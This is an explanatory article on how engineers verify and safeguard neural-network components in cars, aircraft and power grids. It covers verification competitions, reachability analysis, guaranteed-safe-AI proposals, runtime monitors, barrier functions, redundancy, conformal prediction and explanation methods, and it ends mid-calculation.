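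Participants propose many of the problems and choose ones that today's tools have some chance of solving, so the 94 per cent is not the share of safety requirements that engineers could prove for a real machine. A deliberately basic tool, which Kaulen entered as a baseline, settled 46 per cent. In one set of problems about robots working indoors, the winner proved 93 out of 100 properties about a moving camera, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

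Researchers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for some of the best such networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 57 per cent of the photographs correctly. For 35 per cent of the photographs, a verifier could prove that the answer was right and would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Even with such proofs, 57 per cent accuracy would almost certainly be too low for a car's pedestrian detector.

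Verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. The competition's organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool that came fourth, 58 from another, and one from the winner. Wrong proofs are harder to catch than wrong counterexamples, which anyone can test by running the network. In one set of 200 problems about vision transformers, a tool reported proving all of them, while the winner proved 123. The difference could come from a real advance or a bug, and the organisers can't easily tell which, because the set's designers had removed the images with known counterexamples.

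Rounding also causes problems. In a set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, the winning tool proved 34 properties while two other tools found counterexamples to 17, so at least one property got both answers. This can happen because, under the rules, a counterexample that misses by up to 0.0001 gets full marks but doesn't count against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

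### How hard is verification in theory?

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that settles every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Such an algorithm exists only if P equals NP, which is an open problem.

One of the competition's organisers turned 100 puzzles from the logic problem 3-SAT into ReLU networks. The task in each puzzle is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions. Half of each network calculates whether the conditions are met, and the other half rules out inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A verifier that could handle every ReLU network quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables, so NP-complete problems can sometimes be solved in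 practice.

Researchers used to make a stronger claim, based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Encodings like this one extended that claim to verification. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Lower bounds that relied on the hypothesis are now unsupported, but NP-completeness does not depend on it. The refutation also does not provide a fast verifier. Encoding a network as a 3-SAT problem may require far more variables than the network has units, which could cancel the time saved.

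### Proofs about the whole control loop

The ACAS Xu properties concern one piece of advice at a time, but engineers also need proofs about the closed loop, in which each command affects the next.

Closed-loop reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states, such as a range of speeds and distances. It bounds the commands the network could give in any of those states, then uses the equations of motion to calculate a set containing every state the machine could be in one control period later. It repeats these steps from the new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe for the period covered.

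Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, tried four tools on 12 systems of this kind. In one, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's acceleration. The car is travelling at about 30 metres a second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car that suddenly slows down. For the next five seconds, or 50 control steps, the gap must stay at least 10 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that it does, and the slowest took about three seconds.

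Larger problems are much harder, even though none of the controllers had more than a thousand units. Each calculated set has to contain every possible state and usually contains some impossible ones too. The next step starts from all of these states, so the error can grow. For a drone with 12 state variables and a controller with three layers of 64 units, one tool took 33 seconds to verify five seconds of flight. Another had to divide the starting states into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. A third succeeded only with starting ranges 100 times narrower. No tool could prove that a spacecraft would keep to its speed limit for 40 seconds while docking, although simulations showed no problem.

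For 21 of the 23 test cases, at least one tool settled the problem as set. Training can also make a controller faster to verify. For a robot steering around an obstacle, one tool took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single states.

A proof about a control loop depends on how engineers model it. Three tools proved that a network would bring a pendulum into the required range when the network updated its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool modelled the network as responding continuously, and found that the same controller failed.

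The specification can be at fault too. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises a pilot every second to climb or descend. In the test, the aircraft starts about 130 feet above another one and is descending towards it. The requirement is to stay more than 100 feet apart in height for the first ten seconds. The tools considered a pilot who always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations and one who always chooses the worst:

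| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle choice | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | fails |
| 25.5 | fails | fails |
| 28.5 | fails | fails |

The second row is informative because safety there depends on how the pilot responds to the advice. Engineers can learn little about the networks from the last row, because no advice could have met the requirement. Even a pilot who pulled up as hard as the rules permit from the first second would be only about 94 feet above the other aircraft after two seconds.

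### Why cameras are harder

The controllers in these loops receive numbers such as speed and distance, but the braking car's network receives an image. No formula defines which images contain a pedestrian, so engineers cannot give a verifier the set of all such images.

A proof can instead start from a particular photograph. In the competition's object-detection problems, the property to prove was that at least one box would still mark the same object after any small change to the pixels. Such a proof covers every change of that size, including deliberate attacks, but not the next photograph, in which a pedestrian has moved.

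To prove that the car stops in time, engineers need a mathematical model that maps the state of the street to the image. Researchers have tried to build one for TaxiNet, an experimental network that uses a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line and which way it is pointing. A controller uses the estimates to steer.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford trained a second network to generate the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent everything else that can change the image. They attached this generator to a small version of the taxiing network, which gave them a single network with four inputs instead of one per pixel. They could then prove that the aircraft would stay on the runway and move towards the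 centre. Variants of this network now appear in the verification competition, where nine tools settled all 60 problems.

The guarantee applies only to images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues recognised this and measured how much of a set of images the generator could reproduce closely. But the generator has only two numbers to represent cloud, shadows, tyre marks, the time of day and anything lying on the runway. If the training images contained no snow, a proof about the generator does not cover snowy conditions.

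In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues counted how often TaxiNet made each kind of mistake on test images and put those rates into a model of the taxiing aircraft, instead of generating images. A program then calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the runway. This method is easier to apply to a large network, but it assumes that the test images are representative and that, in a given position, each mistake is independent of the previous one. Glare that caused mistakes for three seconds would break the second assumption.

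Another approach is to calculate the image from geometry. In *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), Ulices Santa Cruz and Yasser Shoukry did this for a landing aircraft by working out where the runway's edges would appear in the camera image. The geometry is dependable, but it leaves out rain, shadows and other aircraft.

All three methods are more promising for runways than for streets, because runways have standard markings and few visitors. For the braking car, the generative model would have to produce every kind of pedestrian. If it never generated a person in a wheelchair, the proof would hold only for streets without wheelchair users.

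### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes extending proofs to much more capable AI systems. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of serious harm.

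The proposal is appealing because nobody has to understand or trust the AI. People can use its plan if it comes with a valid proof and reject it otherwise.

Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that mathematical proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. To get a strong guarantee about a machine that operates among people, engineers would need a detailed model of the machine and the people, and accurate measurements of their starting state. Dickson expected guarantees to cover, at best, rough approximations over short periods, and doubted that better AI would change this soon.

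A simple inequality shows how much depends on the model:

P(harm) ≤ ε + P(the model is wrong)

Here ε is the limit the verifier proves within the model. Suppose ε is one in a billion, but engineers are only 99 per cent sure that the model includes everything that matters. The overall limit is then about 1 per cent, and making ε smaller hardly lowers it.

Supporters reply that a model can be cautious instead of exact, which is a good partial answer. The model could allow for a wet or dry road and for a pedestrian moving in any direction at up to running speed. A proof that covers all of these possibilities does not depend on predicting which will occur. But a car designed for the worst case may brake constantly, and the engineers still have to think of the possibilities. The approach works well where physics limits what can happen, as with stopping distances, but much less well where the danger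 depends on how people behave or what an image shows.

Max Tegmark, a co-author of the 2024 paper, argues in *Provably Safe AI* that instead of trying to verify large networks, people should have AI write ordinary code for a task and verify the code, much as they would ask an expert to program a rocket rather than steer it. This approach is sensible for the braking car's planner, but it does not help with the camera, because nobody can write down the rule for it.

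### What Britain's programme has delivered

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. In the original plan, ARIA would build a "gatekeeper", an AI that used world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI systems. It would offer guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Teams would then try it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

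ARIA has changed most of that plan. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and invest more in tools that any capable AI could use, because general models were improving so fast. ARIA therefore cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project, and it later dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the original plan had assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

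So far, the programme has produced mainly research and early tools. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is working with companies on applications. ARIA's accounts of the programme's progress do not mention a car, aircraft or power grid running under a proved guarantee. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA now invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break it.

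The change makes sense because software is the easier place to start. Code defines exactly what software should do on an ideal computer, but no text defines a street that way. But the change also means the programme will provide less evidence than planned about cyber-physical systems.

### What AI-written proofs make cheaper

Proofs about software used to take a great deal of skilled work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system with about 9,000 lines of code, took around 20 person-years. Ammann notes that seL4 later withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. He adds that such proofs have been hard to scale to larger systems. AI can now do much of the work of writing them. People don't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small, well-tested program can check each step.

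AI can also write the verifiers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote most of Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition. Two researchers directed the work over two months. Vibecheck settled 92 per cent of the main problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

For control systems, the greatest saving may be in finding certificates. A certificate is a formula that is difficult to find but easy to check, and whose existence proves that a machine is safe. For a car braking fully towards a stationary pedestrian, one certificate is

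B = v² / (2a) − d

where *v* is the speed, *a* the deceleration and *d* the distance to the pedestrian. The first term is the stopping distance, so B is negative when the car has room to stop. While the car brakes, the stopping distance and the actual distance both shrink at the rate *v*, so B does not change. If B is negative when braking starts, it stays negative, and the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian. At 20 metres a second and 8 metres per second squared, a car that starts braking at 30 metres has B = 25 − 30 = −5, and stops with five metres to spare.

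Any engineer can find that formula without help, but few could find one for a drone with a neural controller. Researchers therefore train a second network to act as the certificate and check it with a verifier. The competition included 80 such problems for a simplified drone. Two tools settled all of them, proving 68 and refuting 12. The designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network that approximates them, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation holds.

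If proofs took less effort, software updates would also be less of a problem, because engineers could have an AI look for a new certificate overnight after retraining a controller. They could also prove many more properties and use a monitor to enforce a proved limit while the machine is running.

Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. A weak specification is easy to satisfy. For example, a network that always outputs 0 meets the requirement that the braking command stay between 0 and 1, even though it never brakes. People also need evidence that the proof applies to the network installed in the car.

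AI can help with some of this, such as suggesting missing cases or fitting a model to data. But checking whether the model is true requires measurements. If a wet road limits the car's braking to 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it relies on the dry-road certificate and starts braking 30 metres from the pedestrian, it will hit the pedestrian at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), even though every step of the proof is correct.

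## Can a system be safe when its learned component is not?

Engineers cannot prove that a camera network will always be right, so they mostly try to design the rest of the car to make the network's mistakes harmless. According to Frueh, Dietterich said at the National Academies' webinar that such systems need guardrails that detect a likely mistake and switch to a more reliable backup. Pappas called such safeguards the field's most immediate challenge.

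### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to test new controllers on dangerous machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. An untrusted controller handles normal operation. In the braking car, this controller consists of the camera network and the planner. A simple, trusted controller serves as the backup, which in this case applies the brakes fully. A monitor selects which controller operates the car.

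Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out how the monitor works. Many times a second, it takes these steps:

1. It reads the planner's command.
2. It calculates where the car would be a moment later if it obeyed.
3. It calculates whether full braking from there would still prevent a collision.
4. If so, it lets the command through. If not, it applies the brakes.

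The third step is necessary because a crash can become unavoidable before the car hits anything. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 mph two feet from a wall.

Suppose the braking car is travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h), takes 0.3 seconds to start braking and then slows by 6 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

15 × 0.3 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 4.5 + 18.75 = 23.25 metres

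so the backup must act by the time the pedestrian is 23.25 metres away. A monitor that checks ten times a second should add 1.5 metres, the distance the car travels between checks.

The monitor does not depend on how the planner or network works, so engineers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again. That would remove much of the difficulty with software updates. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this design as separating a controller's capability from its authority to act. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

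Engineers also have to decide when the backup should hand control back. In traditional Simplex it never does, which is impractical for a car in traffic. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) return control to the neural controller and retrain it while the machine is running. But if control returns as soon as the danger passes, the car may brake, release and brake again in quick succession.

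Even the backup can be a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks while the machine runs instead of requiring the backup to be proven safe in advance. Broadly, the backup keeps proposing complete plans that end in a safe state, and if a new plan fails the check, the machine follows the last one that passed. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions within the group, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

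### A backup that has saved a pilot

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system works on the Simplex principle, with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. It predicts the path the jet would follow in a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

The US Air Force began fitting jets with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona, and his jet fell from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when the system pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

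The designers of the collision-avoidance system ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

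The system is strong evidence that a simple backup can keep a machine safe when its controller is unreliable. More forces are adopting it. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports plans for two types of naval jet, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s. But the F-16 has an easier task than the braking car, because a map can show where the mountains are but not where a pedestrian will be.

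### Control barrier functions

A sudden switch to full braking is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous if a lorry is close behind. Control barrier functions allow a more gradual intervention. A barrier function *h* is a formula that is positive when the machine is safely inside its limits and zero at the edge. For the car, it can be the distance left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v² / (2a)

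where *d* is the distance to the pedestrian, *v* the speed and *a* the strongest available braking. This is the certificate B from the last section with its sign reversed, and it also ignores the delay. At every moment, the car's command must satisfy

dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

where γ is a positive number that the engineers choose. (The general version allows any strictly increasing function of *h* that is zero when *h* is zero.) While *h* is large, the inequality lets it fall quickly. As *h* gets smaller it has to fall more slowly, and at zero it cannot fall at all, so a car that starts within the safe states stays there.

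A program called a safety filter picks the command closest to the planner's that satisfies the inequality. For the car, the inequality becomes

braking ≥ a × (1 − γh / v)

If γ is 1 per second and the car is still travelling at 15 metres a second, the filter requires at least this much braking:

| Distance to pedestrian | h | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|
| 35 metres | 16.25 metres | none |
| 30 metres | 11.25 metres | 1.5 m/s² |
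| 25 metres | 6.25 metres | 3.5 m/s² |
| 18.75 metres | 0 | 6 m/s² |

The filter first intervenes at 33.75 metres. Doubling γ delays the intervention until 26.25 metres, but the filter then has to increase the braking more steeply.

A barrier function is useful only if the machine can always satisfy its condition. The car can, because full braking keeps *h* constant. For a complicated machine, finding a suitable formula is the hardest part of the method.

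Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, got round this difficulty on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. Their filter repeatedly predicts what would happen if the jet made a level turn back the way it came, and takes *h* from the smallest safety margin along that path. It then blends the pilot's command with the turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

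Here β is a positive number that sets how early the backup takes effect. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

In September 2024, a pilot tried to fly past altitude limits and a virtual fence, and the filter stopped every attempt. The jet completed all 14 tests, but it exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g because the filter used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor, the jet bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The filter also intervened further from the floor than it needed to.

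The supervised controller was again a person. Learned controllers had already flown the same aircraft in a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency programme, and in September 2023 one fought a mock dogfight with a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the aircraft does not integrate real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents, so these flights provide little evidence about perception errors.

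*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a learned controller with a barrier-function filter, but in a simulation of the X-62A. A real flight with both would test the engineers' claim much better than either set of flights alone.

### When the measurement is wrong

Simplex and barrier functions both depend on knowing the state of the machine. Suppose the braking car's sensor overstates every distance by 20 per cent. The monitor applies the brakes when the sensor reads 23.25 metres, but the pedestrian is only about 19.4 metres away. By the time the brakes take effect, 14.9 metres are left. The car hits the pedestrian at about 6.8 metres a second (25 km/h), even though the monitor has worked as its designers proved it would.

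If engineers know that the error never exceeds 20 per cent, they can set the monitor to act at a reading of 27.9 metres instead. But a sensor that sometimes reads too high may also read too low. If it reads 20 per cent too low, the car will brake fully when the pedestrian is 34.9 metres away, nearly 12 metres earlier than necessary.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) builds such a margin into the barrier inequality and estimates the network's worst error partly from how densely the training data cover each situation. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) tests the idea on a Segway that located itself with a stereo camera.

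*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) shows how much the margin matters. It reports 1,000 simulated drone flights around an obstacle at each of several levels of error in the drone's estimated state. With an ordinary barrier function, 0.1 per cent of flights ended in an unsafe state at a low level of error, and 17.7 per cent did when the error was three times as large. At the higher level, three filters meant to tolerate errors also failed in 3.8 to 15.7 per cent of flights, while the paper's two new filters did not fail at any level.

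They then tried one of the new filters on a four-legged robot, which underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18 per cent. Like the car with the faulty sensor, it was closer to obstacles than it estimated. The researchers also added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot hit an obstacle in 3 of 10 trials with the ordinary filter and in none of 10 with the new one. The result is encouraging, but a filter that failed in a quarter of trials would still pass ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

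Extra caution can also stop a machine from doing its job. Some filters look for a command that is safe for every position the robot might be in. If the obstacle might be slightly to the left or slightly to the right, no single turn is safe in both cases, and in simulation some robots never got past it. Rober and colleagues avoided this by using a less strict condition, and then replaced that condition with a learned margin. The learned version was faster and less cautious, but it has no formal guarantee. It also needs a limit on the error, which the researchers set to cover the errors they expected.

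For a camera network, that limit is the hardest number to get. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) tries to adapt the filter when unfamiliar inputs make the network's errors larger. A margin doesn't help if the network misses the pedestrian entirely, because there is no distance estimate to correct. A monitor that relies on the same network will miss the pedestrian too, so the monitor needs another way to detect people.

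### Redundancy and shared causes

The car could have two detectors, such as a camera network and a radar, and brake if either finds a pedestrian. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person one time in a million. But suppose that 5 per cent of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, such as heavy rain. The chance that both miss is then

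0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 51 in a million

Almost all of this comes from the shared cause. A third detector with the same weakness would reduce it only to 50 in a million. To reach 2 in a million with two detectors, engineers would have to cut the shared portion from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 programs to the same specification and ran them on a million test inputs. More than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the failures were independent.

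Neural networks seem to have a similar problem. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors made by image-recognition networks and people. Networks with very different designs tended to get the same images wrong, but the overlap between networks and people was only slightly greater than chance. An attentive driver may therefore catch more of a camera network's mistakes than a second camera network would, although getting a driver to take over in time is a separate problem.

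The carmaker has to measure the shared portion for its particular camera and radar, since these experiments do not give it. That takes a lot of driving, because at 51 joint misses per million encounters, testers would see about one in every 20,000.

A backup also gives little protection against a fault in hardware that it shares with the main controller. In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared during a night flight. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, the pilot had reported a mission computer fault that left him unable to determine his altitude. The jet had no automatic ground-collision avoidance system, and Taiwan's air force asked the United States to speed up installation. But in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor points out that the system gets its data from the mission computer, so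 it would not work if that computer had failed.

Redundancy can also add false alarms. If the car brakes whenever either detector reports a pedestrian, it makes nearly all the needless stops that each would cause alone. Engineers could instead use three detectors and require two to agree. If the detectors' errors were independent, this would miss about 3 pedestrians in a million and remove most of the needless braking. Both benefits would shrink if the errors had shared causes, since two camera networks may misclassify the same shadow as a person.

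### Can a network report its own doubt?

The monitor would get an earlier warning if the network reported high uncertainty when it was likely to be wrong. Frueh describes a car that slows down and takes more pictures when its network reports high uncertainty. For this to work, the uncertainty has to be calibrated, which means that about 90 per cent of the boxes given a confidence of 0.9 should contain a person.

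Engineers can often calibrate simple scores by adjusting one or two numbers, which takes little data. The National Academies note that a car can check some of its predictions on the road, because within a few seconds it can observe where a pedestrian went. They found no general method for more complex predictions, such as the future paths of everyone at a junction.

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee without requiring engineers to understand the network. To apply it to the distance estimates in the braking car, they would:

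1. record *n* new encounters in which they know the true distance
2. calculate how much the network overstated the distance in each
3. sort these errors from smallest to largest
4. take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and call it *q*
5. subtract *q* from every later estimate.

The guarantee is

P(true distance ≥ estimate − q) ≥ 1 − ε

With 999 encounters and ε at 1 per cent, *q* is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 3 metres, the monitor should act when the network's estimate is 26.25 metres instead of 23.25. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, but the margin is larger.

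The guarantee assumes that the new encounter and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect how probable they are. A change of season or city can break this assumption, and so can treating consecutive video images as separate encounters. The guarantee is also an average. If 5 per cent of encounters happen at dusk, the margin could be large enough in 99.5 per cent of daytime encounters but only 90 per cent of those at dusk, and the overall figure would still be 99 per cent.

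Like testing, conformal prediction needs a great deal of data to guarantee a very small error rate. For ε to be one in a million, step 4 requires at least 999,999 recorded encounters. The method is more practical for warnings that may occasionally be wrong. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses it to tell test pilots when to abort a manoeuvre. The researchers calibrated the warnings on simulated flights, so the guarantee holds for real flights only if they resemble the simulations.

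Because such guarantees depend on familiar conditions, engineers also want to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, calls this check a prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on new data. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA's proposed guidance goes further by having engineers monitor the network's outputs and its internal representation of the situation as well as its inputs.

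Many detectors compare the network's internal features for a new image with those for its training images. They can detect a new kind of object only if its features differ from those of familiar objects. If a network represents an electric scooter almost exactly as it represents a bicycle, the detector will not flag the scooter.

In 2023, Jingyang Zhang and colleagues compared many such detectors on standard image sets. They measured how often a detector rated a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, where guessing would score 50 per cent. One leading method scored about 96 per cent when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only about 78 per cent when they were similar. Similar images are probably the greater concern for a car, since a new kind of wheelchair looks much like an old one.

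Even a good detector would raise many false alarms, because unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose it flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar encounters and 5 per cent of familiar ones, and that one encounter in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms will then be correct. A car could reasonably ease off the accelerator at each alarm, but braking hard every time would be intolerable. Its maker could also save the images. Dietterich recommends that companies use such cases to collect more data, retrain the network and validate it again.

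### Machines that cannot simply stop

A backup needs a safe state to reach. A car can usually stop, a helicopter can land, and an aeroplane with enough fuel can circle. But stopping is dangerous on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway, and an aeroplane about to land has few good alternatives. The F-16's system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause an accident.

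Runtime assurance also adds parts that can fail, gives attackers more targets, and can increase the evidence needed for certification. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against it when a simple controller can do the job alone.

Power grids have no easy safe state, because switching off the supply is one of the harms engineers are trying to prevent. A filter can still limit what a learned controller does. Suppose the controller adjusts equipment at the end of a rural line, where the voltage is 1.04 times its normal value and must not exceed 1.05. If each step raises the voltage by 0.01 and the controller's output is three steps, the filter allows only one. As with the car, this depends on an accurate model. If each step actually adds 0.015, one step will raise the voltage to 1.055, which is over the limit.

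In 2021, Thanh Long Vu and colleagues used a different method for a learned controller that disconnects some customers after a fault so that the voltage can recover. They added a barrier function to the controller's training reward, with a very large penalty near the voltage limits. The method worked in simulations of a standard 39-node test grid. But a training penalty does not stop the finished controller from giving a bad command, and Hobbs and colleagues note that only a filter on the commands can guarantee safety in operation.

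There is less evidence from working grids. Ruisheng Diao and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had installed a learned voltage controller in a control centre in Jiangsu, China, where it exchanged data with the grid's management system every five minutes. They evaluated it in numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid. These studies are more realistic than ones on an invented test case, but they don't show how the controller performs when it runs the grid by itself.

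Power grids already have simple, trusted backups called protection relays, which disconnect a line when its current and voltage indicate a fault. These relays contain no learned component and usually work very well. On 14 August 2003, however, a relay in Ohio responded to heavy current and low voltage as if there were a short circuit, and disconnected an important line that had no fault. The line's power shifted to other lines, other relays disconnected those, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Disconnecting a line can protect it but endanger the grid, so a monitor for a learned grid controller has to predict how the rest of the network will respond before it uses its backup.

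## Do explanations make these systems safer?

A monitor can stop the car even if nobody knows why the network missed a pedestrian. The maker's engineers still need to know why before they can repair the network, and other people need explanations for other purposes. Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, report on a German research seminar whose participants defined an explanation as something that makes a typical member of a particular group understand a particular event. In their example, a satnav takes a driver off the motorway and straight back on to avoid an accident in between. An engineer could understand the detour from the full log of traffic messages, but most drivers need a symbol on the map.

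### Four audiences

At least four groups of people might want an explanation from the maker of the braking car:

| Audience | What they want to know | Time they have |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What made the network miss this person, and whom else will it miss? | Days or weeks |
| Certifier | Does the network rely on sensible features throughout its operating conditions? | Months |
| Driver or other operator | Should I rely on the system now, or take over? | Seconds |
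| Accident investigator | What did each part receive and do, and in what order? | Months, but only with the data the car recorded |

In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, the aviation agency EASA sorts the people who need explanations into two groups. Developers, certifiers and investigators want details of how the system works inside. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other users need "operational" explanations, which have to suit the task, the user's expertise and the time available.

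For investigators, EASA asks mainly for good records. The system should record its inputs and outputs in order whenever it is operating, and an aircraft should store them in memory that survives a crash. Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 metres a second and takes 20 images a second. Its log might show that the network marked a pedestrian at 32 metres, missed them in the next six images and marked them again at 25 metres, when the car had no time to spare. An investigator could then explain the late braking without knowing why the network missed the pedestrian.

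EASA sees no need for, or benefit from, giving operators a real-time explanation when time is critical. The explanation can come afterwards, or beforehand as training, which EASA calls "latent explainability". This is sensible for the braking car, which may have only a quarter of a second to spare. An explanation can therefore rarely help a driver during an emergency stop, but it might help the driver decide an hour earlier whether to rely on the car in heavy rain.

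### How the main methods work

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the network's output. One simple kind uses the gradient, which is how much the network's confidence would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Another covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the confidence falls. When the network misses a pedestrian, there is no detection box to explain, so the engineer has to explain the score where the box should have been. A heat map shows where in the image the network responded, but not what it responded to. If the area around a pedestrian's legs lights up, the cause could be the legs or the stripes of the zebra crossing behind them.

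Feature attribution gives each feature a number instead of a colour. A popular version uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among its players. Here the players are features of the image, and the winnings are the network's confidence that a person is present. The share of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

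where *n* is the number of features, the sum covers every set *S* of features without *i*, |S| is the number of features in *S*, and v(S) is the network's confidence when only the features in *S* are visible.

With two features, the formula takes the average of what a feature adds alone and what it adds to the other one. Suppose an engineer hides the person, the zebra crossing, or both, and gets these results:

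| Visible features | Network's confidence |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Crossing only | 0.3 |
| Person only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The two shares are

person: ½ × [(0.5 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.3)] = 0.5

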